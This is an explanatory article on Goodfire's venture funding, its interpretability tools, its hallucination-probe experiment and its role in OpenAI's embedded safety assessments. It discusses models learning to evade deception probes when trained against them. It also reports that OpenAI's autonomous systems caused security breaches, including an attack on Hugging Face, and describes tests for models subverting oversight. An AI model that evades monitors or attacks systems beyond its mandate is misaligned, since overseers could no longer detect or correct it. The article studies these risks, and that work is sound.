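# Mainstream venture capital rounds for interpretability and AI safety startups

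## Goodfire's $50 million Series A, April 2025

Since 2024, ordinary venture capital firms have invested in startups whose products grew out of AI safety research, the study of how to understand, test and control AI models so that they do not cause harm. The most complete example is Goodfire, a San Francisco company that builds tools for looking inside AI models. It raised $50 million in April 2025. Ten months later it raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, which it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Later in 2026, OpenAI explored buying the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

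In a venture round, a young private company sells new shares to investment funds. The lead fund negotiates the price and often takes a board seat, and the others usually buy on the same terms. The first sizeable round is the seed, followed by the Series A and Series B. The share price implies a valuation for the whole company, which people quote either without the new money (pre-money) or with it (post-money). Investors who pay $50 million at a post-money valuation of $250 million own a fifth of the company.

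Grants paid for most early safety research. A grant buys no ownership, and the donor can be content if the research turns out well. A venture fund has to return money to its own backers. Startups seldom pay dividends, so the fund needs the startup to list on a stock exchange or sell to a larger company. Because many startups fail, the fund's stakes in the survivors must sell for many times what it paid. The wait for a return is long. In *Powering AI Innovation*, Menlo Ventures, which led Goodfire's Series A, describes the rounds it leads as commitments of seven to ten years.

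Goodfire works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Engineers can read every number inside a model, but not what each one means. Strad, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a further difficulty called superposition, in which each artificial neuron contributes to several concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that helps to separate these concepts. It learns to convert the model's internal numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and to rebuild the original numbers from that list. Since only a few entries can be active at a time, each tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, or "feature". Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. They can then strengthen or suppress it and observe how the model's output changes.

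### The founders, the seed round and the Anthology Fund

Eric Ho and Dan Balsam came to this field from RippleMatch, whose recruiting software matched job seekers with employers. Ho had co-founded the company, and Balsam was its founding engineer. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, both left in 2023, convinced that reducing the risks of AI mattered most. That December, Ho published an argument for doing safety work inside companies. He wrote that for-profit organisations could grow much faster than non-profits and draw on a different pool of money. He also expected startups that solved short-term safety problems to end up well placed to work on long-term ones. His argument depends most on this last claim, which holds only if the problems customers will pay to fix resemble the dangers that worry safety researchers.

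The third founder, Tom McGrath, had co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind. He left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on next, where he wrote a document that matched much of what Ho and Balsam believed. The three founded Goodfire in June 2024. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

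Two months later, Goodfire had raised its first funding, a $7 million seed round. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) lists Lightspeed Venture Partners as the lead investor and Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures and Bluebirds Capital as participants, along with several individuals. Most of the announcement is about developers who need to debug AI systems. The company description at the end mentions the aim of reducing catastrophic risks.

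Lightspeed's reasoning was almost entirely commercial. Its *Goodfire* (2024) argued that engineers can correct ordinary software by changing one line but cannot edit a large language model so precisely. It said that more training is expensive and may disturb the whole model, and that rewriting prompts soon stops helping. Lightspeed saw interpretability as a third way to correct models, and expected demand for it to grow as governments required companies to explain what their AI systems do.

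Menlo made its seed investment through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund that it launched in 2024 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic said that Menlo financed the fund, and The Information traced the money to a $1.35 billion pool of Menlo's. Anthropic contributed access to its products and research, plus $25,000 in free model credits for each startup. Tools for trust and safety were one of the fund's five areas of interest, and Menlo wanted those tools to be profitable. Menlo also had a large financial interest in Anthropic, having first invested in early 2023 and led a large round in 2024.

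### What Goodfire was selling

In December 2024, before the Series A, Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service that let developers inspect and adjust the features of two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. To identify these features, Goodfire had run text through the models, recorded their internal activity and trained sparse autoencoders on the recordings. Developers could search the features by topic, or supply examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour and let Ember find the features that distinguished them. They could also give just a short description of the behaviour they wanted, and Ember would choose the features and set their strengths.

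In one demonstration, Goodfire suppressed a model's features for celebrities, and the model could then describe Brad Pitt only in vague terms, without his biography. In another, it built a classifier of financial sentiment from features for ideas such as "business expansion", which Strad reports was 75 per cent accurate. Developers could also strengthen the features associated with refusal to make a model harder to trick into giving harmful answers. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) describes a more everyday use, finding the components behind a wrong answer and disabling them.

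The same controls thus served safety and ordinary customisation, and they could also push a model towards harm. Haize Labs, an early user, attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, and being able to provoke bad behaviour is useful for that work. Contrary Research names two other early users: Rakuten, the Japanese e-commerce group, and Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception.

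Ho said in Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI* that intervening inside a model "remains crude and at a high level and not precise".

Ember's list prices can't have justified a $50 million investment either, and investors were paying for what the technology might become. Contrary Research gives the prices as $0.35 per million tokens (fragments of text) for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger, with a cap of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer that ran the larger model at the cap continuously for a year would have paid about $50,000. Fast Company reported that Goodfire also earned money by sending teams to help clients understand and control their models, but Goodfire published no revenue figure.

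The best scientific evidence for that future came from outside language models. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, had built Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from every domain of life to predict the next nucleotide, or DNA letter, in a sequence. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the model's twenty-sixth layer. Some of the features corresponded to boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. Others marked sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA, structural elements of proteins, or stretches of viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes. No one had trained Evo 2 specifically to recognise any of these. Most of the features that the researchers compared with known genome annotations had high F1 scores, meaning they found most of the real cases with few false alarms.

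Biologists already knew every item on that list. This made the items useful for testing the method, since a feature can be checked only against something already known, but recovering them was not yet discovery. In the funding announcement, Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu credited Goodfire's tools with extracting "novel biological concepts", though he named none. Strad, writing after the round, said the aim of further collaboration was to find new concepts. The safer reading is that by April 2025 Goodfire had shown it could recover known biology from a model's internals, and that it and Arc hoped to find more. Either way, the value to Arc was scientific and had little to do with safety.

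### Who invested

Goodfire announced the round on 17 April 2025. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names seven investors and mentions unnamed others.

| Investor | Kind | In the seed round? |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures (lead) | Generalist firm; shareholder in Anthropic and its partner in the Anthology Fund | Yes, through the Anthology Fund |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | Generalist firm | Yes, as lead |
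| B Capital | Generalist firm | Not named |
| Wing | Generalist firm | Not named |
| Work-Bench | Generalist firm | Yes |
| Anthropic | Lab-affiliated investor | Only as Menlo's partner in the Anthology Fund |
| South Park Commons | Other: a technologists' community that also invests | Yes |

Five of the seven investors are generalist firms that invest across technology for financial return and have no stated safety mission. None is a safety-focused fund, meaning one that says it picks companies partly for their effect on AI risk. So this was mainstream money, but much of it came from investors who already knew the company. Four of the seven, including the lead, had invested in the seed round. An existing shareholder knows the business better than a new investor does, but it also gains on paper when the price of its earlier shares rises. A new outside lead would have been stronger evidence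 of wider market demand for interpretability.

### The reasons they gave

Deedy Das, the Menlo partner who led the investment and joined Goodfire's board, argued mainly from demand. He told Fast Company that companies in law and finance have sensitive uses for AI that are not feasible today because they would be relying on a black box whose decisions they cannot explain. If Goodfire could explain those decisions, those companies could become customers. In Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), he argued more broadly that AI models will be everywhere and that people will not be comfortable letting systems they do not understand govern their lives. This is closer to a safety argument, but as an investment thesis it still depends on that discomfort leading to sales.

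Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the investment only in terms of safety, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, and a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly. Anthropic also had a practical interest in the subject. When it raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, it listed deeper research in mechanistic interpretability among the uses of the money, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. Goodfire's progress could help Anthropic's own researchers whether or not the investment made money.

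Ho, who was raising the money, argued that nobody knows how to fix models' failures because nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. That argument applies both to a bank with an unreliable chatbot and to a laboratory worried that a future model might deceive it. He told Fast Company that Fortune 500 companies were already asking for help with faulty reasoning in the models they used. A month before the round, Goodfire had described on its website a much larger ambition to understand and design superintelligent AI and to make the transition to a world with such systems safe.

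In February 2026, Work-Bench attributed its seed and Series A investments to community and long-term conviction. It had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed RippleMatch before Goodfire existed. These reasons concern the founder and would have applied nearly as well if Ho had started a company in another field. B Capital, Wing and South Park Commons gave no reasons in the announcement.

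Among the investors who explained their decision, only Anthropic based its case on safety. These public statements were written to make a company look good, and they do not show how each firm weighed the deal in private. The commercial case also had a weakness that had little to do with the quality of the research. The leading AI developers have the greatest need for interpretability, and Contrary Research listed their ability to build the tools themselves as a key risk for Goodfire. Anthropic, a Goodfire shareholder, already had its own interpretability team. Contrary also cited Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, who had argued that these methods alone may not reliably catch a deceptive model. Researchers have no independent record of which concepts a model uses, so they cannot easily check their explanations of how it works.

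### Anthropic's stake and the price of the round

Menlo said Goodfire was the first company in which Anthropic had invested directly. PYMNTS credits The Information with reporting the same on the day of the announcement. Menlo was well placed to know, as a shareholder in Anthropic and its partner in the Anthology Fund, and no account of the round contradicts it. Anthropic had already supported Goodfire's seed round indirectly, by lending its name and technology through a fund that Menlo paid for.

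The size of Anthropic's investment is much less certain. Neither Goodfire nor Menlo disclosed it when they announced the round. *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest*, a trade article from AIM Research, puts it at $1 million but gives no source. The article also says the money came through the Anthology Fund, which does not fit with Menlo's description of a direct investment or with Anthropic's statement that Menlo finances the fund. The amount may still be right. If it is, Anthropic supplied 2 per cent of the round and received about half a per cent of the company or less, too little to give it much control or to make much difference to Goodfire's budget.

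Anthropic's endorsement was worth more to Goodfire than the small sum it invested, because backing from a leading AI developer is useful evidence that the science behind a new kind of tool is serious. Goodfire advertised $59 million from "Menlo, Lightspeed, Anthropic and other leading investors" on *Customer Stories*, a page for potential clients. (The two announced rounds total $57 million; Goodfire did not explain the difference.)

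Neither Goodfire nor Menlo published a valuation for the Series A. Contrary Research puts it at $200 million and AIM Research at $250 million, but neither cites a source or says whether its figure includes the new money. Both figures could be right if Goodfire was worth $200 million before the $50 million investment and $250 million after it. In that case, the new shares made up a fifth of the company. Other readings of the two figures put the share between a sixth and a quarter.

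## Goodfire's $150 million Series B, February 2026

Goodfire announced its Series B on 5 February 2026, less than ten months after the Series A. B Capital, a generalist firm with more than $9 billion under management, led the round. According to the press release, carried in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), existing investors Juniper Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, South Park Commons and Wing also took part. The new investors were DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures (the investment arm of the business-software company) and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

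B Capital had already invested in the Series A, so an existing shareholder negotiated the price for the second round in a row. The three new investors are better evidence of outside demand, although none of them set the price.

Juniper is the only safety-focused fund on the list. DNV, an industrial assurance company that committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund, says Juniper invests only in AI assurance. In *Juniper Ventures*, a page on the website of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, Juniper says it wants founders who are "incredibly ambitious about technical AI safety" and gives Goodfire as an example. Nobody disclosed how much Juniper invested. It probably didn't supply much of the $150 million, since $2.5 million is a notable commitment to its fund.

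Neither the press release nor Goodfire's own announcement names Anthropic. Anthropic may still have invested, because both investor lists end with "and others" and Goodfire's lists have been incomplete before. *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire* (Chesley, 2025), written for Work-Bench, lists Metaplanet and Halcyon Ventures among the Series A investors, but Goodfire had named neither.

### The price

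If the $1.25 billion valuation is post-money, investors in the round bought 12 per cent of the company (150 ÷ 1,250). If it is pre-money, they bought about 10.7 per cent (150 ÷ 1,400). Goodfire did not specify which, but post-money is more likely. Startup Intros (2026), a funding database, lists the valuation as post-money, though it cites no source and rounds the figure to $1.3 billion. Work-Bench, a shareholder, wrote that the round was "bringing the company's valuation to $1.25B", which also suggests a post-money figure.

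On that reading, investors valued the company at $1.1 billion before the new investment. Goodfire was most likely valued at $250 million after its Series A, judging by the figures for that round. If so, B Capital paid about 4.4 times as much per share as it had in April 2025, or somewhat less if Goodfire issued shares to employees in between.

Startup Intros puts Goodfire's total funding at $207 million, the sum of the three announced rounds, while Ben's Bites, summarising a Bloomberg report, puts it at $209 million. The extra $2 million is probably the same unexplained sum that Goodfire had included in the total it advertised to customers.

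### From inspecting models to designing them

Goodfire had pitched its Series A on Ember, which let developers inspect and adjust models that others had already trained. By the Series B it was promoting a "model design environment", mainly for scientific discovery and "intentional design", which covers monitoring and debugging models as well as controlling what they learn during training. By June 2026, Goodfire was calling the platform Silico and offering access on request.

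The change began well before the round. Eric Ho used the phrase in July 2025 in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, where he hoped for richer control over training. The February press release described Goodfire as one of the "neolabs", companies pursuing new ways to train models that they think the largest developers have neglected. Investors could hope for a much larger return from a better way to train AI than from a debugging tool.

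B Capital's stated reasons for investing fit this larger ambition. Yanda Erlich, the partner who spoke for the firm, had been a senior executive at Weights & Biases, whose software helps machine-learning teams track their experiments. He said he had watched thousands of those teams monitor their models without being able to understand why the models behaved as they did. He argued that Goodfire could steer what models learn, make them safer and more useful, and extract the knowledge they contain.

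Erlich spoke for the lead investor, so he had an interest in praising Goodfire, but his experience is relevant because it concerns the kind of customer Goodfire needs. It shows that many teams had the problem, though not how much they would pay to solve it. Like Menlo, he presented safety as one of several benefits. The press release gives no reasons from DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures or Schmidt.

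### How intentional design works

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, explained the idea in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which the company published the day it announced the funding. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data or the objective, and train again. They can see the results but have little control over what the model learns during training.

During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates a gradient, a long list of small changes to the model's internal settings that would make it do better on each example. Developers normally accept all of these changes or none. McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time.

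Intentional design starts by breaking the gradient into recognisable parts. A sparse autoencoder supplies a set of features, each with a direction in the model's internal space. For every token in the text, Goodfire calculates how closely the gradient lines up with a feature's direction (their inner product) and multiplies the result by how active the feature is. The average over the text estimates how much the example would affect the concept that the feature represents. In the pirate example, the concepts identified this way included encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So", which had nothing to do with maths.

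A person can then say in ordinary language what the model should not learn. Because each feature has a label, software can match an instruction such as "stop talking like a pirate" to the relevant parts of the gradient.

Leaving those parts out is the hard step. McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate directions fails because training on the data still rewards pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. His alternative, which he calls "not fighting backprop", is to avoid methods that work against what the model is learning from the data. He says that suitable algorithms exist and lists published work that inspired Goodfire, but he does not describe the company's own method.

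McGrath concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem in other ways, for example by generating maths solutions without the accent. The method would matter more when nobody had foreseen that the model would learn something unwanted. He imagines a language model that checks every training example against a written constitution and determines what the new model should learn from it. Goodfire's techniques were far from this in February 2026, when they could shape only relatively simple behaviours and rewire small circuits.

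### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's main evidence came six days later, in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). The paper addresses hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely, could in principle reduce hallucinations, but checking every claim in a long answer takes a lot of work. *Features as Rewards* instead took the score from probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property, such as whether a claim is true, from a model's internal activity.

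The team worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to mark each one as supported or hallucinated. The team used these labels to train one probe to locate claims and another to estimate the chance that a claim was false. When that chance was high enough, Gemma maintained, retracted or corrected the claim in a separate context.

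Two more probes then scored the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic. The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model being trained. Training lasted 360 steps.

The full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. For each suspect claim, the system generated 32 possible responses and used the probes to choose one.

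Goodfire said in its funding announcement that it had cut hallucinations in half. That figure is for the trained model combined with its monitoring system; with the trained model alone, hallucinations fell by about a tenth. When the team used the monitor and inserted its corrections with the original Gemma, which had no extra training, hallucinations fell by roughly 31 per cent, so more than half of the announced improvement was available without changing the model.

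The monitor also caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those it caught, the model corrected 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the other 42 per cent.

The side effects were small. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not become more accurate by saying less. Its scores on most standard tests changed by a point or less, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

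The cost may matter most to a customer. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so the probes could have learned its mistakes and been given credit for them. The team checked samples by hand to guard against this.

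The experiment tested only part of McGrath's proposal. The researchers used scores from the probes in fairly standard reinforcement learning. They did not divide a gradient into features or choose which lessons to keep.

### The objection to training on interpretability

The funding announcement started an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* asked whether the round was a big deal for interpretability. One critic replied that it was a mildly big deal, mainly because a company now existed to measure misalignment with interpretability tools and then train against the measurement. He expected this to make interpretability harder overall.

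*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (Benson, 2026) uses the safety community's name for this practice, "The Most Forbidden Technique". Suppose training penalises a model whenever a probe detects deceptive reasoning. The model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to deceive them in a way the probe cannot detect. In the second case, developers have lost their means of detection and may believe they have solved the problem. Critics therefore want to keep interpretability as a held-out test, one that is not used in training.

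Benson wondered whether Goodfire's approach might escape this problem, since it selects parts of a gradient rather than simply punishing bad thoughts. A commenter, JBlack, replied that it would work only if Goodfire could interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts that nobody understood.

McGrath had anticipated much of this. He agreed that naive training against a probe teaches the model to fool it, but said that modest changes, such as reading the probe from a frozen copy, had held up in Goodfire's experiments. He also suggested using different tools for training and testing. Training requires tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a final test happens only once and can use slower, more thorough methods. He called these solutions hypothetical. On LessWrong, he added that he would endorse the technique for a risky training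 run, such as one for a frontier model (one of the most capable models), only if there were a strong solution to this problem.

The hallucination experiment supports part of his reply. The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could not raise its score by changing its own internals. It had to write text that the probes scored as a good correction. When Prasad and colleagues later ran the same probes on the trained model's own activity, the shares of claims it fixed and retracted hardly changed. The probes still worked after training, although the critics' argument suggests that training might have made them fail.

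But that test covered a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training could change the result. They think it was easier for Gemma to learn to correct itself than to evade the probe. This may not hold for a deceptive model, and deception is the critics' main worry. The test also reused the probes that had supplied the reward, whereas McGrath's plan depends on a separate tool remaining accurate. JBlack's objection also remains open because it concerns the gradient method, which the experiment did not use.

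Some safety researchers defended the work. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that all training applies pressure to an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are worse than others. The author did not know whether training against one probe would disable other kinds of tool, and wanted people to find out. A commenter objected that AI developers would not wait for the answer, and would assume that any technique that improved their models was harmless until someone proved otherwise.

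Who does the research therefore matters. The critic in TheManxLoiner's thread thought the experiments were worthwhile but did not think Goodfire was the best organisation to run them, given its commercial aims and past use of non-disparagement agreements with employees. McGrath replied that Goodfire's default paperwork no longer included such agreements, and accepted that the issue was a barrier to trust.

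### Customers, revenue and the market in science

Goodfire's clearest commercial example at the time of the round was its work for Prima Mente, a healthcare startup that had built a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, fragments that circulate in the blood. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls the startup one of Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, and said the scientific literature had no data on the diagnostic value of length.

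Goodfire called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). It goes further than the earlier work on Evo 2, which recovered biology that scientists already knew. But it is mainly a finding about one model, and doctors would need evidence from other patients before relying on it. It is also some evidence of a market, because a company with a scientific model had a use for Goodfire's help. Goodfire kept working in this area and published research on genetic variants and materials discovery in April 2026.

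The announcement also named the Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners but did not specify which of them paid. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the page for a podcast interview with McGrath and Dan Balsam, mentions a first wave of "blue-chip customers". The best usage figure dates from August 2025, when Contrary Research reported that the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling every month. It gave no starting point and attributed the growth to hundreds of researchers. Goodfire published no revenue figure with the Series B, but it was building a sales operation by July 2026, when the jobs site TrueUp listed 25 openings at the company, including six in marketing and growth and four in sales.

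The critic on LessWrong thought most of the money was in selling to frontier model developers, and could not see how else investors expected to make their money back. McGrath said Goodfire was highly unlikely to sell to them and that they would be "terrible customers", because there are very few of them and each would want exclusive rights. Goodfire would also have to reveal its methods to install them, and the customer could then continue without Goodfire. McGrath did not rule out selling the developers monitoring tools, or training methods that had met a high standard of safety.

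The DeepMind researcher agreed that the leading developers were a poor market, and doubted that one would pay more than about $25 million for techniques it could rediscover itself. He thought companies that adapt open models were better prospects, and that reliable scientific discoveries could be lucrative. He also thought the investors might have made a speculative bet on an exciting field without a strong business plan.

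The critic still expected a leading AI company to eventually get Goodfire's technology by buying the startup. Later that year, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, according to The Information.

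## OpenAI's reported $5 billion approach to Goodfire, 2026

On 16 November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. While staff tried to understand how, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times.

One of the breaches was probably the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's autonomous systems carried it out, and the details alarmed people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could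 not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI therefore had a practical reason to want tools for examining a model's internals during training.

The acquisition story comes from one news organisation, The Information. Seyfferth (2026) credited it when repeating the story the same day for a German web magazine, in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd. Dollar*. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, also relayed the story in a brief news flash, *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* (2026). Neither outlet confirmed it independently.

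The talks ended without a sale. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, summarised the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He wrote that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell to OpenAI. Presumably that meant working with several developers, which would be difficult if one of them owned Goodfire. "More valuable" could mean the eventual return for shareholders or the benefit for AI safety. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can consider both.

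### What the price is worth as evidence

A price above $5 billion would have been more than four times the $1.25 billion valuation that Goodfire had announced nine months earlier. If Goodfire issued no more shares after February, the Series B investors would have received $600 million at a price of $5 billion for the 12 per cent stake they had bought for $150 million. The Series A investors had paid $50 million for a fifth of the company, based on the most likely valuation for that round, which Goodfire never confirmed. The Series B round would have reduced their stake to about 17.6 per cent, worth $880 million. Anthropic's small stake, if it cost $1 million, would have brought in about $18 million from OpenAI, its closest rival.

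Nobody received the reported $5 billion, and a price explored in talks is much weaker evidence than a completed round. In February, investors paid $150 million at an agreed price and stood to lose it if they were wrong. A figure from acquisition talks may be a formal offer, an opening position or one side's hope, and the buyer may not yet have examined the company closely. The total can also be misleading because buyers often pay for startups partly in their own shares and may hold back some of the price until key employees have stayed for several years.

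Even a firm offer would have differed from a venture valuation, which is based on the price of a minority stake. OpenAI would have gained control of Goodfire, including its research team and the power to stop rivals from using its tools. That control might be worth $5 billion to OpenAI and much less to anyone else. The offer would also have been poor evidence of demand from the banks, law firms and scientific companies that Goodfire's investors had hoped to reach.

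In February, the Google DeepMind researcher who defended Goodfire's work had doubted that a leading developer would pay more than about $25 million for techniques it could rediscover itself. OpenAI reportedly considered paying 200 times as much, but for the researchers as well as their techniques, so he may still have been right about the techniques. The critic on LessWrong had expected, also in February, that a leading AI company would get Goodfire's technology by buying the startup. He was right that one would be interested, though Goodfire remained independent.

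### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

On the day the story appeared, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of four groups carrying out embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work inside an AI developer with agreed access to its models and records. The announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also named Apollo Research; METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models; and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes the earlier talks as being about "a possible acquisition or partnership". The assessment may be the partnership that resulted.

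Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

Tom McGrath had said in February that Goodfire was highly unlikely to sell to the leading developers, though he made an exception for monitoring tools. Monitoring a training run fits that exception. Debugging one could go beyond it, depending on how OpenAI uses the results. If OpenAI kept adjusting its training until Goodfire's tools no longer detected a problem, it would run the risk that critics of training on interpretability had described. It could avoid this by using the tools only to find the cause of a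 fault and checking the repair with a different method.

### How the other assessors' terms differ

The other three groups have questions to answer whose results could embarrass OpenAI. Apollo Research, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned and under control. OpenAI has set out four claims for Apollo to assess:

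- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests do not provoke it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Any of these could turn out to be false. Goodfire has no comparable claim to confirm or reject.

METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample from versions of the model saved during the run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI had also reached a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems.

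Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

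Both Apollo and Transluce accepted limits on what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce controls its own report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

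These restrictions matter because the reports are meant for people outside OpenAI, who need to judge how much an assessor saw. Apollo and Transluce can therefore say publicly when a restriction has affected their conclusions. Redaction is less of a problem for Goodfire's main audience, OpenAI's researchers, who can already see the confidential evidence. Outsiders will have to rely on what Goodfire publishes.

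In September, OpenAI had signalled that it wanted some control over timing when it published principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes its findings. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It also lets a company announce a repair before the public hears about the fault.

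### Critics of the programme

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had picked credible partners, but he wrote that Goodfire's part "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That fits the published terms, under which Goodfire applies its own product to a client's problem and the client is the main user of the results. Such work may do more for safety than an audit if it helps OpenAI correct a model during training, but it does much less to help the public judge whether OpenAI is safe.

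Most other critics focused on the evaluators' access. On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic said it would set up a similar programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems they had not thought to ask about.

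Tomek Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". OpenAI had fired Korbak in October, so he was not a neutral observer. But he had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what such work required. His remark was about the whole programme, but it applies especially to Goodfire.

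OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and could request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The critics in NPR's story did not single out Goodfire, and the story included no response from the company.

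Two of the assessors agreed with the critics about access. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and it later said its terms fell short of its own standards. By early December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

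### The conflict of interest

Goodfire is examining OpenAI's models while Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. Anthropic's stake is probably too small to give it any influence, but Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, has a stronger conflict. Menlo partner Deedy Das joined Goodfire's board, and his firm profits when Anthropic does well against OpenAI. A director would not normally see a client's confidential data, and a contract can forbid Goodfire's researchers from sharing it. OpenAI presumably accepted this risk when it gave Goodfire access to its models.

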